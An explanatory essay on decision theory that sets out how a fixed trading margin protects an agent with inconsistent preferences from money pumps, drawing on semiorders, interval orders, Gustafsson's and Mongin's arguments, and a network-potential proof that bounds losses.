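# Thresholds, semiorders and trading margins as protection against money pumps

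## What is a trading margin, and what loss is it meant to prevent?

A trading margin is a fixed minimum gain that an agent, such as a person, firm or trading program, must expect from an exchange before agreeing to it. An agent with a margin of 50 cents turns down a swap with an expected gain of 30 cents and accepts one with an expected gain of a dollar. The margin is meant to protect the agent from a money pump, which is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with what it had at the start and less money. Agents with inconsistent preferences are vulnerable to money pumps. The obvious remedy is to find and remove the inconsistency, but this can take a lot of work when there are many items to compare. Using a margin takes much less work, since the agent only has to pass up small gains.

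### Preferences that run in a circle

In decision theory, an agent prefers A to B if it ranks A higher, and is indifferent between them if it ranks them equally. Transitivity is the property of preferences that philosophers have debated most, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). Preference is transitive if an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Indifference is transitive if an agent that is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, is also indifferent between A and C. An agent that can compare every pair of items, and whose preference and indifference are both transitive, usually has a utility function, which gives each item a number so that the agent prefers A to B exactly when A's number is larger.

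A preference cycle is a chain of items in which the agent prefers each item to the one before it and the first to the last. No utility function can represent such a cycle. If the agent prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, then B must have a higher utility than A, C a higher utility than B, and A a higher utility than C, which is impossible.

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes gave the standard example in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (1955) and credited the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. A department head offers a Mr. S. three posts: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500 or assistant professor at $6,000. Mr. S. prefers the full professorship to the associate one because the extra prestige outweighs $500, and he prefers the associate professorship to the assistant one for the same reason. But he prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, because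 the $1,000 difference in salary outweighs the prestige.

Suppose Mr. S. is an assistant professor. The department head offers to make him an associate professor for a small payment, and Mr. S. pays $25. He pays another $25 to become a full professor. The department head then suggests that he would rather be an assistant professor, and starts to name a condition for arranging that too. The story ends there, but a third payment of $25 would return Mr. S. to his original job, $75 poorer, and nothing in his preferences would prevent another round.

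Davidson and colleagues used the story to support a simpler complaint, that such preferences cannot guide a choice because whichever job Mr. S. takes, he prefers another. They also considered the objection that Mr. S. makes his choices at different times, so he may have a consistent ranking at each moment and change his mind in between. They replied that a preference is better understood as a disposition that lasts for a while, with single choices as evidence of it, and that they would reconsider their verdict on Mr. S. if he had in fact changed his mind. A money pump therefore requires preferences that stay the same during the trading.

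The money-pump argument also needs assumptions about money. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a stamp collector pays 10 cents a swap, and the argument makes two assumptions about her. She must be able to compare packages of stamps and money, and every swap she prefers must be worth some payment to her, whatever she has already paid. With a trading margin, preferring a swap no longer guarantees that she will pay for it.

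### The trading rule

Call the judged gain *g*. This is the most the agent would pay, at the moment of choice, to swap one item for another if it had no margin. Let *p* be the price of the swap and *m* the trading margin. The agent accepts if and only if

*g* − *p* > *m*.

With *m* = 0, the agent accepts any swap that it judges will leave it even slightly better off, as Mr. S. does. With a positive margin, it accepts a swap only if the price is below *g* − *m*. The table applies a $0.50 margin to two cycles, one with small judged gains and one with large ones.

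| Swap | Small cycle: judged gain | Price must be below | Large cycle: judged gain | Price must be below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A for B | $0.30 | −$0.20 | $3.00 | $2.50 |
| B for C | $0.20 | −$0.30 | $4.00 | $3.50 |
| C for A | $0.40 | −$0.10 | $2.00 | $1.50 |
| Whole round | $0.90 | −$0.60 | $9.00 | $7.50 |

In the small cycle, the agent refuses all three swaps even when they are free. An exploiter (someone who chooses which trades to offer, in what order and at what price, to profit from the agent's inconsistency) could pay the agent to trade but would lose more than 60 cents a round, so the margin stops the pump. In the large cycle, the exploiter charges a little under $2.50, $3.50 and $1.50 for the swaps and collects almost $7.50 a round, compared with almost $9 without the margin. The margin makes this pump slightly less profitable but does not stop it.

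An agent that never pays for anything can never lose money, so this may look like a trick. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) rules it out with the principle that if you strictly prefer X to Y, there must be some amount, perhaps a tiny one, that you would give up to have X. The trading rule is compatible with this principle for every swap the agent would make for free, because if *g* is greater than *m*, some positive price is low enough. The margin reduces the number of such swaps. An agent that judges B 30 cents better than A, and keeps A anyway, has a preference it does not act on. Someone who goes only by behaviour would say that it has no preference there. The theory of semiorders describes it the same way, with strict preference beginning only above a fixed threshold in utility.

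### Why small cycles are likely

Mr. S.'s cycle arises because he decides some comparisons by prestige and another by salary, and such a cycle can be any size. Other cycles come from imperfect judgement. A nearly coherent agent is one whose judged gains differ only slightly from those of some agent with a single consistent utility function. If that utility is measured in money, the consistent agent's judged gains add up to zero round any closed chain, because it ends with the item it started with. The gains in the small cycle add up to 90 cents, so the errors must also add up to 90 cents. For example, an agent that valued A and B equally and C at 10 cents less would judge the three swaps at 0, −10 and +10 cents, and an error of 30 cents on each would produce the small cycle. In the large cycle, at least one judged gain must be wrong by $3 or more, which is a slight error if the items are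 cars but a large one if they are cups of coffee.

Research on human choice suggests that such errors are more likely when options are close in value. In the model from *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* (2019), each option has a value plus a random disturbance, and the chooser takes the option with the higher total. The closer the values, the more easily the disturbance reverses the choice. *Stochastic heuristics for decisions under risk and uncertainty* (2024) describes how people choose more consistently as their preference gets stronger, across a wide variety of tasks. Lee and Pezzulo (2026), in *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, add that choices between options of similar value are also slower, and that uncertainty about the values likewise makes choices slower and less predictable.

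Suppose three items are worth exactly the same and an agent decides each of the three comparisons between them by a separate coin toss. Two of the eight equally likely results are cycles, one in each direction, so a cycle occurs a quarter of the time. If one item is far better than the others, a cycle requires a large error, because every item in a three-item cycle loses one comparison. Cycles due to error should therefore occur mostly among items of nearly equal value, where the judged gains also tend to be small. This reasoning assumes a fresh error in each comparison. If an agent overvalues A but uses the same wrong value every time, that error won't produce a cycle.

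### The just-noticeable difference

Psychologists studied thresholds in perception long before decision theorists took them up. The just-noticeable difference is the smallest difference between two options that a chooser can reliably detect. In early experiments with weights it turned out to be proportional to the weight that people started from, a regularity known as Weber's law:

just-noticeable difference = *k* × *I*,

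where *I* is the intensity of the reference stimulus and *k* is a constant, the Weber fraction. If *k* is 5 per cent, someone who can just tell 105 grams from 100 needs 210 grams to notice a difference from 200. The threshold has no sharp edge. *Weber's Law as the emergent phenomenon of choices based on global inhibition* (2025) gives a version in terms of probability: choose how often the person must pick the heavier weight, and the difference needed to reach that frequency is again proportional to the reference weight. Gustav Fechner took the law to be about perception, with sensation growing as the logarithm of the stimulus. Wilhelm Wundt thought it came from the way people judge one sensation against another, which is closer to what a trader does with values. A margin of 50 cents does not follow Weber's law, since it is the same for a coffee and for a car. An agent whose errors grow with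 the price of the goods might want a margin that grows too.

### Three reasons to leave a swap alone

Suppose someone offers an agent B in exchange for A, and the agent keeps A. Three quite different things could be going on.

If the agent cannot detect any difference between two options, it has no judged gain to compare with a margin, and it might as readily accept a swap for nothing as refuse it. An exploiter who can detect smaller differences can use that willingness.

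Or the agent may see that B is 30 cents better and decline the trade because of its margin. The margin is a policy that the agent can tighten, relax or abandon. If the agent's judgement was right, refusing cost it 30 cents.

Trading may also have real drawbacks, such as postage, a broker's fee, an hour of haggling or the risk that the goods never arrive. If the swap costs 50 cents to carry out, the agent is 20 cents better off keeping A, and an agent with a consistent utility function would keep it too.

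A margin differs from a cost of trading, although both make an agent turn down small improvements. If the other party pays the postage on a swap that would gain an agent 30 cents, an agent that was worried only about postage will trade, but an agent with a 50-cent margin will still refuse. The margin also doesn't reduce the gain from a trade the agent accepts, so an agent that accepts a swap with a net gain of 80 cents keeps all 80 cents.

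An early online discussion conflated the two. Stuart Armstrong's *Money pumping* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that agents are vulnerable to money pumps only to the extent that they depart from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for ranking gambles by expected utility. A commenter asked whether an agent would still be vulnerable if it treated every exchange as having "frictional costs", if only the effort of working out its own preferences precisely enough. The commenter modelled the friction as a chance that the exchange fails and leaves the agent with neither object, so the new object's utility would have to be, say, 10 per cent higher than the old one's before the agent would trade.

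One reply was that no other agent could pump this agent, although it would miss some certain gains, and missing a certain gain is much like taking a certain loss. The reply's second point was that if exchanges really do fail that often, the agent breaks none of the axioms, because all its caution is in its estimate of the probability. The reply is right about the agent in the question, which has a definite utility for each object. Every swap it accepts raises that utility, so no series of swaps can lead back to the start. But an agent whose judged gains already form a cycle can still be pumped. If the items in the large cycle are worth about $10 each, gains of $3, $4 and $2 are all well above a 10 per cent margin, so the agent accepts every swap.

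Other replies in the same thread discussed an agent that is wrong about the 10 per cent risk. Someone could sell it insurance against failed exchanges, even though its exchanges never fail. It could also accept losing trades. If it holds a gamble worth −$100 and is offered one worth −$105, it believes that it has a 10 per cent chance of ending up with neither, so it values the swap at −$94.50 and accepts. Ten such swaps, each 5 per cent worse than the last, would leave it with a gamble worth about −$163. An agent with accurate beliefs and a flat margin in money would see a loss of $5 and refuse. A flat margin also avoids the problem that "10 per cent higher" has no clear meaning unless utility has a natural zero, which the usual methods of measuring utility do not supply.

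### Exploiters and foresight

Actual money pumps seem to be hard to find. In another forum thread, *Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, the person asking had looked on and off for months without finding a convincing case. The thread's explanations are plausible guesses: the profit on each trade is too small, finding someone's cycles costs more than they yield, and people change their behaviour after losing money. If these guesses are right, exploiters' own costs already protect agents from the smallest cycles, which a modest margin also stops.

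An agent might instead try to avoid the loss through foresight, and *Money-Pump Arguments* shows how well this works. Suppose Mr. S. holds the full professorship and knows that he will get three offers in turn: the assistant professorship, then the associate professorship, then the full professorship again for a fee. He foresees that he would accept the last offer, so taking the associate professorship would leave him where he began, minus the fee. He prefers the assistant professorship to that outcome, so he stops there and avoids the loss.

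The department head can rearrange the offers, however. Mr. S. may first pay a small fee to keep the full professorship for good. If he declines, he may take the associate post. If he declines that too, he may take the assistant post or keep the full professorship for nothing. At the last step he would take the assistant post, so at the middle step he would take the associate post, which he prefers to the assistant post. He foresees that declining the first offer would leave him with the associate post, and he would rather pay the fee, so he pays to keep what he already has. A margin wider than his judged gain from full to assistant professor would lead him to refuse the assistant post at the last step. He would then keep his post at every step and pay nothing.

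Whether a trading margin is a good defence in general depends on which cycles have gains small enough for it to stop, what the exploiter knows and can offer, and how many good trades the agent gives up.

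## Can an agent be exploited through differences it treats as no difference?

An agent with a trading margin behaves as if it were indifferent between items that are close in value. If an exploiter could move the agent to a much worse item through a series of trades, each with a loss too small for the agent to act on, and then charge it to trade back, the margin would create a new money pump. Whether this can happen depends on what the agent does when it is indifferent.

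### Coffee, bread and cheese

Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, imagined a coffee drinker who prefers a cup with one cube of sugar to a cup with five. Suppose there are 401 cups, running from one cube to five, each a hundredth of a cube sweeter than the one before. The drinker is indifferent between any cup and the next but prefers the first to the last. If indifference were transitive, he would be indifferent between the first and the last too. Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, likens this to the sorites paradox, in which a heap of sand seems to stay a heap whenever it loses one grain.

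Luce took the idea from the English economist Wallace Armstrong. *Um desenvolvimento desviante na teoria da escolha* (Aggio, 2025) traces its history. Armstrong had studied psychology at Cambridge, and from 1939 he argued against the new theory of consumer choice, which sorted bundles of goods into sets of equally good ones. In his example, a person with some bread and some cheese repeatedly gives up a little cheese for a little bread. The person is indifferent to every step, yet may end with a combination that is clearly better or worse than the original. Armstrong put this down to "the imperfect powers of discrimination of the human mind". Others had come close to the idea before him. Edgeworth wrote of a just perceivable increment in 1881, Pareto compared the chooser to a balance that does not register very small weights, and Georgescu-Roegen wrote about psychological thresholds in 1936.

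The psychologist Ward Edwards objected in 1954 that Armstrong had misunderstood the just-noticeable difference, which is a statistical idea. Luce accepted this and presented his theory as a non-statistical analogue. A sharp threshold idealises perception, but it describes a trading margin exactly, because the agent chooses the size of the margin.

### Semiorders

Write *a* P *b* if the agent strictly prefers *a* to *b*, and *a* I *b* if it prefers neither to the other. Luce called the pattern in the coffee example a semiorder and gave axioms for it. Scott and Suppes (1958), in *Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement*, simplified them to three, which must hold for all items *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*:

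- **S1.** Never *a* P *a*. The agent does not prefer anything to itself.
- **S2.** If *a* P *b* and *c* P *d*, then *a* P *d* or *c* P *b*. Given two strict preferences, the agent must also prefer the better item of one pair to the worse item of the other.
- **S3.** If *a* P *b* and *b* P *c*, then *a* P *d* or *d* P *c*. If three items form a strict chain, no fourth item can be indifferent to both ends of it.

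An agent with a utility function *u* and a fixed threshold *δ* satisfies all three conditions. S1 holds because no item exceeds itself by more than *δ*. S2 holds because whichever of *a* and *c* has the higher utility exceeds both *b* and *d* by more than *δ*. S3 holds because *a* exceeds *c* by more than 2*δ*, so *d* cannot be within *δ* of both.

Scott and Suppes proved that the reverse also holds for any finite set of items. If an agent's preferences satisfy the three axioms, there is a utility function such that

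*a* P *b* if and only if *u*(*a*) > *u*(*b*) + *δ*.

They set the threshold at 1, but multiplying every utility by *δ* changes it to *δ*. Their proof first ranks the items. Item *x* ranks at least as high as item *y* if the agent prefers *x* to everything it prefers *y* to, and if everything it prefers to *x* it also prefers to *y*. An agent's strict preferences can therefore reveal a ranking of items between which it is indifferent. They then number the items from the bottom up, spacing the numbers so that one item's number exceeds another's by more than 1 exactly when the agent strictly prefers the first item. Infinite sets need further conditions.

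The trading rule fits this form if the judged gains all come from one utility function measured in money. An agent that holds *b* accepts *a* at price *p* exactly when *u*(*a*) − *p* > *u*(*b*) + *m*, so the margin *m* is the threshold. If the judged gains form a cycle, no such utility function exists and the theorem does not apply.

The threshold can differ from item to item. Peter Fishburn, who according to Aggio did much of the later work on intransitive indifference in the 1960s and 1970s, studied a more general structure called the interval order, which keeps S1 and S2 but drops S3. Each item has a range of values instead of a single number, and the agent prefers *a* to *b* only if all of *a*'s range lies above all of *b*'s. Suppose an agent can value three mugs to within 50 cents, at $10, $12 and $14, but can only place a painting somewhere between $8 and $16. It ranks the mugs strictly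 and is indifferent between the painting and each mug. This violates S3, because the agent is indifferent between the painting and each end of a strict chain.

A threshold that grows with value, as in Weber's law, does not break S3. If an agent prefers *a* to *b* only when *a* is worth at least 5 per cent more, the threshold is constant on a logarithmic scale of value.

### Why strict preference cannot run in a circle

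Suppose *a* P *b* and *b* P *c*. By S2, either *a* P *c* or *b* P *b*. S1 excludes *b* P *b*, so *a* P *c*, and strict preference is therefore transitive. It follows that strict preferences cannot form a cycle, because transitivity would make an item in the cycle strictly better than itself, which S1 also excludes.

The proof does not use S3, so it also holds for interval orders. An agent can therefore demand a wider margin for a painting than for a mug without creating a cycle.

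With a utility function, the result follows immediately, because the agent strictly prefers one item to another only if the first has higher utility. This version of the proof works even if the agent uses a different threshold for every pair of items, as long as no threshold is negative.

### Drifting downhill

However, a series of swaps, each between options an agent is indifferent between, can leave it with something it likes less than what it started with. Suppose an agent values A at $1.20, B at $0.60 and C at nothing, and has a threshold of $1. It is indifferent between A and B and between B and C, since each gap is $0.60, but it strictly prefers A to C.

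Suppose the agent starts with A and accepts any free swap that is not strictly worse. An exploiter offers it B for A, and then C for B. The agent accepts both and now holds C, which it would pay to exchange for A. If it pays only for strict improvements, it will pay just under 20 cents, because A minus 20 cents is worth exactly $1 more than C. It then has A again, and the exploiter can repeat the offers.

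The agent might be even more careless and apply "not worse" to the item and the price together. Then it would pay 40 cents to exchange A for B, because the combined loss of $1 does not exceed the threshold. It would even give away a dollar, since A without the dollar is not strictly worse than A with it. The table compares these two agents with one that follows the trading rule with a $1 margin. A negative price is a payment to the agent.

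| Swap | Change in utility | Price limit: careless about items and prices | Price limit: careless about items only | Price limit: $1 trading margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A for B | −$0.60 | $0.40 | $0 | below −$1.60 |
| B for C | −$0.60 | $0.40 | $0 | below −$1.60 |
| C for A | +$1.20 | $2.20 | below $0.20 | below $0.20 |
| Whole round | $0 | $3.00 | below $0.20 | below −$3.00 |

The agent with the margin keeps A. If it starts with B, it keeps B, because A is only 60 cents better. If it starts with C, it pays up to 20 cents for A and then stops. An exploiter would have to pay it more than $3 to take it round the circle.

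The same holds for any number of swaps. The changes in utility around a closed chain add up to zero. If the agent accepts *n* swaps and each leaves it better off by more than *m* after counting the price, it has received more than *n* × *m* in money by the time it is back where it started. An agent that accepts any package up to *m* worse can lose as much as *n* × *m* on the same chain. The two agents have the same utilities and threshold, and differ only in what they do when neither option is better by more than the threshold.

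*Eliciting the Just-Noticeable Difference* (Dziewulski 2016) is mainly about fitting semiorders to shopping data, but it includes a result that limits how the drift can work. The result concerns chains of items in which the agent either strictly prefers each item to the one before or is indifferent between them. If such a chain has at least as many strict steps as indifferent ones, the last item has higher utility than the first. A chain that returns to its start must therefore have more indifferent steps than strict ones. In the example, the exploiter needs two free swaps to earn one payment. With Luce's coffee, the exploiter might need dozens, and each swap takes time and has to go unnoticed.

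The margin also protects an agent that cannot taste a difference of a hundredth of a cube of sugar, as long as it keeps the cup it has whenever it notices no difference. The agent does not need to know how much sugar is in either cup.

### Adding a dollar to the worse item

An exploiter might try to overcome this reluctance by adding a small payment, on the assumption that an agent indifferent between A and B would prefer B plus a penny to A.

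In one version of this idea from online discussion, an agent strictly prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C. The agent starts with C, pays a dollar to swap it for B, and pays another dollar to swap B for A. The exploiter then offers C plus a dollar in exchange for A. The agent accepts because it considers C as good as A and also gets a dollar. It now has C again and is a dollar poorer than when it started.

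An agent with semiorder preferences can't have a cycle of strict preferences, because if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. An exploiter would have to use a pattern that semiorders do allow, in which the agent is indifferent between A and B and between B and C, but strictly prefers A to C. If the agent starts with A, the exploiter could offer it B plus a penny, then C plus another penny, and then charge it to return to A.

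Whether the penny works depends on what indifference means. The economist Tapas Majumdar distinguished two kinds in 1957, in a discussion of Armstrong that Aggio summarises. In the first, the advantages of one option exactly compensate for those of the other. Any extra penny then tips the balance, but this kind of indifference is transitive, so it creates no opening for a money pump. In the second, the options are too close for the agent to distinguish. This kind need not be transitive, so it can create an opening, and a penny usually makes no difference to it.

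For the agent with the $1 margin, B plus a penny is still 59 cents worse than A. The exploiter would have to pay the agent more than $1.60 to trade A for B and again to trade B for C, and would recover less than 20 cents when the agent traded C back for A. It could skip B and offer C plus a dollar for A, as in the online version, but that package is 20 cents worse than A, and the agent would want more than $2.20 on top of C. Any bribe large enough to persuade the agent to trade is larger than the loss in utility, so it leaves the agent better off.

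### Boxes and lottery tickets

Another approach is to try to turn intransitive indifference into a cycle of strict preferences, which the ordinary money pump can exploit. The philosopher George Schumm proposed a way to do this in 1987, using objects that differ in three respects.

Suppose three gift boxes each contain a coffee, a jam and a cheese, and each product comes in three grades, worth $1.20, $0.60 and $0. The first box has the best coffee, the middle jam and the worst cheese. The second has the middle coffee, the worst jam and the best cheese, and the third has the worst coffee, the best jam and the middle cheese. An agent with a $1 threshold compares the boxes product by product. It notices no difference between the first and second boxes in coffee or jam, but it prefers the second box's cheese, so it prefers the second box. For the same reason, it prefers the third to the second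 and the first to the third.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson reviewed such devices in *A Money-Pump for Acyclic Intransitive Preferences* (2010) and argued that neither small payments nor several dimensions were enough. Schumm's device works only against an agent whose indifference is intransitive in the same way on all three dimensions, so an agent with just one intransitive trio, such as our A, B and C, is not exploited. Gustafsson's own device replaces the dimensions with chance, so a single trio is enough.

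The agent chooses between three lottery tickets. A wheel stops on red, blue or green, and each ticket pays out one of the three items:

| Ticket | Red | Blue | Green | Average value if the colours are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ($1.20) | B ($0.60) | C ($0) | $0.60 |
| 2 | B ($0.60) | C ($0) | A ($1.20) | $0.60 |
| 3 | C ($0) | A ($1.20) | B ($0.60) | $0.60 |

Gustafsson then applies a dominance principle. An agent should strictly prefer one ticket to another if the first ticket's outcome is at least as good in every state of the world and strictly better in some state with positive probability. The states must not depend on which ticket the agent takes. The agent is indifferent between B and A on red and between C and B on blue, but it prefers A to C on green, so it should strictly prefer ticket 2 to ticket 1. By the same reasoning, it should strictly prefer ticket 3 to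 ticket 2 and ticket 1 to ticket 3, which gives it a cycle of strict preferences.

An agent that applies its threshold to each colour separately will pay almost 20 cents for each exchange, because A minus 20 cents is still $1 better than C. After three exchanges it has its original ticket again and is almost 60 cents poorer.

But the trading rule applies to the swap as a whole. Going from ticket 1 to ticket 2 costs the agent 60 cents on red or blue and gains it $1.20 on green. If the colours are equally likely, the average gain is zero and the agent refuses. If they are not, some tickets are worth more than others, but their average values still form a single utility function, so the agent's strict preferences between tickets cannot cycle.

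Gustafsson could correctly reply that this agent violates his dominance principle, but the principle is much less appealing for an agent with thresholds than it sounds. It treats a loss of 60 cents on red and another on blue as no loss, because each is below the threshold. By the underlying values, ticket 2 does not dominate ticket 1, because it is worse on two of the three colours. A weaker principle requires the agent to prefer a ticket only if it is strictly better in every state. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that only this weaker principle has everyone's support, and that Gustafsson's argument depends on the stronger one.

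The reply is less convincing if the agent really cannot detect differences of less than $1, because it then cannot know about the losses on red and blue. It sees no difference on two colours and a gain of $1.20 on the third, so it judges each exchange to be worth 40 cents on average, or $1.20 round the circle. Adding a trading margin still helps. With a $1 margin the agent refuses all three exchanges, and a 40-cent margin would have been enough. Changing the odds does not help the exploiter, because the three probabilities always add up to one. The judged gains still add up to $1.20, while the three margins add up to $3.

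Mongin raised two other objections to Gustafsson's argument. The first is that the exploiter does not control the agent's beliefs. If the agent thinks the wheel never stops on red, it no longer has a reason to prefer ticket 1 to ticket 3, and the cycle disappears. Mongin called the result a well-behaved ordering, but it does not seem to be one. Comparing colour by colour, the agent still prefers ticket 3 to ticket 2 and ticket 2 to ticket 1, yet it is indifferent between tickets 3 and 1. If it accepts free swaps when indifferent, the exploiter can move it from ticket 3 to ticket 1 for nothing, then charge it for trading back to ticket 2 and again for trading back to ticket 3.

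Mongin's other objection is that preferences may depend on the state of the world. Suppose a rock climber is choosing between Mont Blanc (4,810 metres), Monte Rosa (4,633) and Gran Paradiso (4,061), and notices a difference only between the highest and the lowest. His tickets pay out according to how fit he is next year. If he is in excellent shape, he will find all three climbs equally dull, and if he is in mediocre shape, he will find them equally horrendous. He will prefer Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso only if his fitness is fair. The tickets now produce only one strict preference, which is too few for a cycle because a cycle needs three.

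Mongin rejected the obvious fix, which is to use a coloured wheel instead of the climber's fitness, because the climber would still be uncertain about his fitness and so would have no definite preference between the mountains on any given colour. But treating the nine combinations of colour and fitness as the states of the world appears to restore the cycle. On green, ticket 2 gives Mont Blanc and ticket 1 gives Gran Paradiso. The climber prefers Mont Blanc if his fitness is fair and is indifferent otherwise. On red and blue, he is indifferent between the tickets whatever his fitness. If he thinks all nine combinations possible, Gustafsson's principle requires him to prefer ticket 2, and the same reasoning applies to the other two exchanges. Weighing small losses against large gains is therefore a more dependable defence than relying on preferences to have the right structure.

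### Choosing with nothing in hand

The trading rule governs when an agent should give up what it has, so it gives no guidance to an agent that has nothing yet and must choose from a menu, like someone picking a first flat or one of several job offers.

The natural extension is to choose any option that nothing else on the menu beats by more than the threshold. Dziewulski uses this rule to describe consumers, and Fishburn worked out which patterns of choice it allows. From a menu of A, B and C, the agent may take A or B but not C. If it takes B, it gets an item worth 60 cents less than A, and the margin then makes it refuse to exchange B for A even for free. It will not lose any more, but it may keep the inferior item indefinitely.

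An agent loses at most one threshold in a single choice of this kind, but it can lose more over a series of choices if the exploiter can take away its current item before each menu. For example, a tenant whose lease ends every year may take flat B when offered A or B, then C the next year when offered B or C. In the third year the landlord offers C again, or A for an extra 19 cents. The tenant pays for A, which was available in the first year without the extra charge. This is the same downhill drift as before, with menus instead of swaps. The tenant can prevent it by treating last year's flat as the current holding whenever it is still on the menu, and moving only if another flat is better by more than the margin. This rule does not help with the first choice, or when last year's flat is no longer on the menu.

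#### Breaking ties by utility

The agent could instead use the threshold only for swaps, and choose from menus by underlying utility. It would then take A over B and B over C. Even an agent that knows only its strict preferences can do this. Luce showed that a semiorder contains a complete ranking, which a third item can reveal. The agent prefers A to C but does not prefer B to C, so A must be better than B. It prefers A to C but does not prefer A to B, so B must be better than C.

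Gilboa and Lapson (1995), in *Aggregation of Semiorders*, go further and argue that the utility function behind a semiorder is almost unique, so the sizes of utility differences have meaning as well as the order of the utilities. This near-uniqueness requires a rich set of options. With only A, B and C, the utilities could just as well be $1.80, $0.90 and $0, which produce the same strict preferences with a threshold of $1.

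Breaking ties with the wrong ranking can create a cycle. Suppose the agent breaks ties in reverse alphabetical order. It then chooses B over A and C over B, where it is indifferent, but A over C, where the difference exceeds the threshold. A safe ranking has to agree with all the strict preferences. One always exists, because strict preferences in a semiorder never form a cycle.

The agent must also settle the ranking in advance. A 50-cent margin stops the small cycle with judged gains of 30, 20 and 40 cents. But if the agent returns to those judgements each time it chooses from a menu, it will choose B over A, C over B and A over C, and pay for each choice. An exploiter that can keep taking away the agent's current item could then collect almost 90 cents a round, as if there were no margin. A fixed ranking prevents the agent from cycling, though it requires the agent to overrule at least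 one of its judgements.

#### Remembering past options

An agent can also use its memory to avoid being exploited. The LessWrong post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that the standard argument has the agent treat every choice as its last. An agent that looks at the whole sequence of choices can avoid ending up with something worse than an option it turned down.

The tenant passed over A in the first year and remembers it when choosing between B and C. C is more than a dollar worse than A, so the tenant takes B. As long as last year's flat stays on the menu, the tenant never ends up with a flat more than one threshold worse than the best one they have turned down, however many menus follow. A tenant without this memory could lose up to a threshold every year.

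Gustafsson objects to this in *Money-Pump Arguments*. He considers an agent that can take A at once or go on to a second choice, between B and a slightly worse version of A. The agent has no preference between B and either version of A. If it goes on and picks the worse version of A, it ends up with less than it could have had. It might avoid this by remembering that it could have had A, and taking B. Gustafsson replies that A is no longer available at the second choice, so having passed it over is a sunk cost, and only the options still open should matter. In his view, the agent's mistake was going on instead of taking A.

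This is a strong point against the claim that rationality requires an agent to use its memory, but a weaker one against using memory as a policy. The agent has no preference between B and the worse version of A, so by its own preferences it loses nothing by letting its memory decide. Gustafsson also describes this pump as a poor scheme for the exploiter, because the agent need not choose the worse version of A. It may take B, and then the exploiter has only exchanged one item for another.

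## Which preference cycles does a margin stop, and how much can be taken through the rest?

When an agent's judged gains form a cycle, no single utility function represents them, so whether a margin protects the agent depends on how large the gains are and what the exploiter can offer.

Each item is a point in a graph, and each possible swap is an arrow from the item the agent gives up to the item it receives. The number on each arrow is the judged gain from that swap. A closed chain is any route along the arrows that ends where it began, and its cycle mean is the average judged gain per swap.

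### Charging and subsidising

Some exploiters can only charge, like a shop that exchanges goods for a fee but never pays its customers. At a price of zero or more, the agent accepts a swap only if the judged gain is above *m*, so one weak step breaks the whole chain. The margin stops this exploiter if

smallest judged gain in the cycle ≤ *m*.

Other exploiters can also pay the agent to trade, for example with a trade-in bonus. They can get past a weak step by subsidising it and recover the money on the stronger ones. The agent accepts any price below *g* − *m*, including a negative one, so over a lap of *n* swaps the exploiter's take can come as close as it likes to

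*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ − *n* × *m*.

This amount is positive exactly when the cycle mean is above *m*. The margin therefore stops a subsidising exploiter if

cycle mean ≤ *m*.

The cycle with judged gains of $3, $4 and $2 has a smallest gain of $2 and a cycle mean of $3. The table shows the limit that the take per lap approaches at different margins.

| Margin | Exploiter that only charges | Exploiter that can also subsidise |
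|---|---|---|
| $0 | $9.00 | $9.00 |
| $1.00 | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| $1.99 | $3.03 | $3.03 |
| $2.00 | nothing | $3.00 |
| $2.50 | nothing | $1.50 |
| $3.00 | nothing | nothing |

At a $2 margin, the agent refuses to swap C for A even for free, which stops an exploiter that can only charge for trades. But the agent accepts if the exploiter also pays it one cent. The exploiter can therefore charge 99 cents for B and $1.99 for C, pay one cent for the return to A, and keep $2.97.

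The subsidies grow as the margin approaches the cycle mean. At a margin of $2.90, the exploiter can charge almost 10 cents for the first swap and almost $1.10 for the second, but must pay more than 90 cents for the third, so it keeps less than 30 cents. If the agent starts with C, the exploiter has to make that payment first and hope that the agent keeps trading.

The two conditions differ much more when the gains in a cycle are uneven. If the gains are $10, $10 and 10 cents, a 10-cent margin stops an exploiter that can only charge for trades, but one that can also subsidise them can take almost $19.80 a lap. An agent that does not know which kind of exploiter it will meet should base its margin on the cycle mean.

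The cycle-mean condition also has to hold for closed chains that are not preference cycles. Suppose an agent judges B to be $5 better than A and C to be $5 better than B, but C only $1 better than A. Its ranking is consistent, with C first and A last, but the amounts don't add up. With no margin, it would pay almost $10 to go from A to C through B, then accept a little over $1 to go straight back to A, so the exploiter gains almost $9 a lap. The judged gains are $5, $5 and −$1, with a mean of $3, so a $3 margin stops this pump too.

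### Why a wide enough margin limits the total loss

An exploiter can switch between cycles, offer detours and stop at any point. A margin at least as large as the largest cycle mean on the map still protects the agent, because there is then a utility function *u* such that every trade the agent accepts raises *u* by more than the trade's price.

The proof rests on a standard fact about networks of points and arrows. Har-Peled (2009), in *Network Flow V*, defines a potential as a number for each point, chosen so that the weight on every arrow is at least the number at its end minus the number at its start. He proves that a potential exists if and only if no closed chain has a negative total weight. Reversing the signs gives the result for judged gains, assuming a finite number of items and judged gains that stay fixed:

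1. Subtract *m* from the judged gain on every arrow. Each cycle mean falls by *m*, so no closed chain now has a positive total.
2. For each item, consider every route that ends there, including the route with no swaps, whose total is zero. Let *u* of the item be the largest total of reduced gains on any of these routes. There is a largest total because going round a closed chain never adds anything, which leaves only the finitely many routes that visit no item twice.
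3. Take any arrow from *x* to *y*. One way to reach *y* is to follow the best route to *x* and then this arrow, so *u*(*y*) ≥ *u*(*x*) + *g* − *m*.
4. The agent accepts the swap from *x* to *y* only at a price below *g* − *m*. The price is therefore below *u*(*y*) − *u*(*x*).

Adding up the prices over any sequence of accepted trades gives

total paid < *u*(last item) − *u*(first item).

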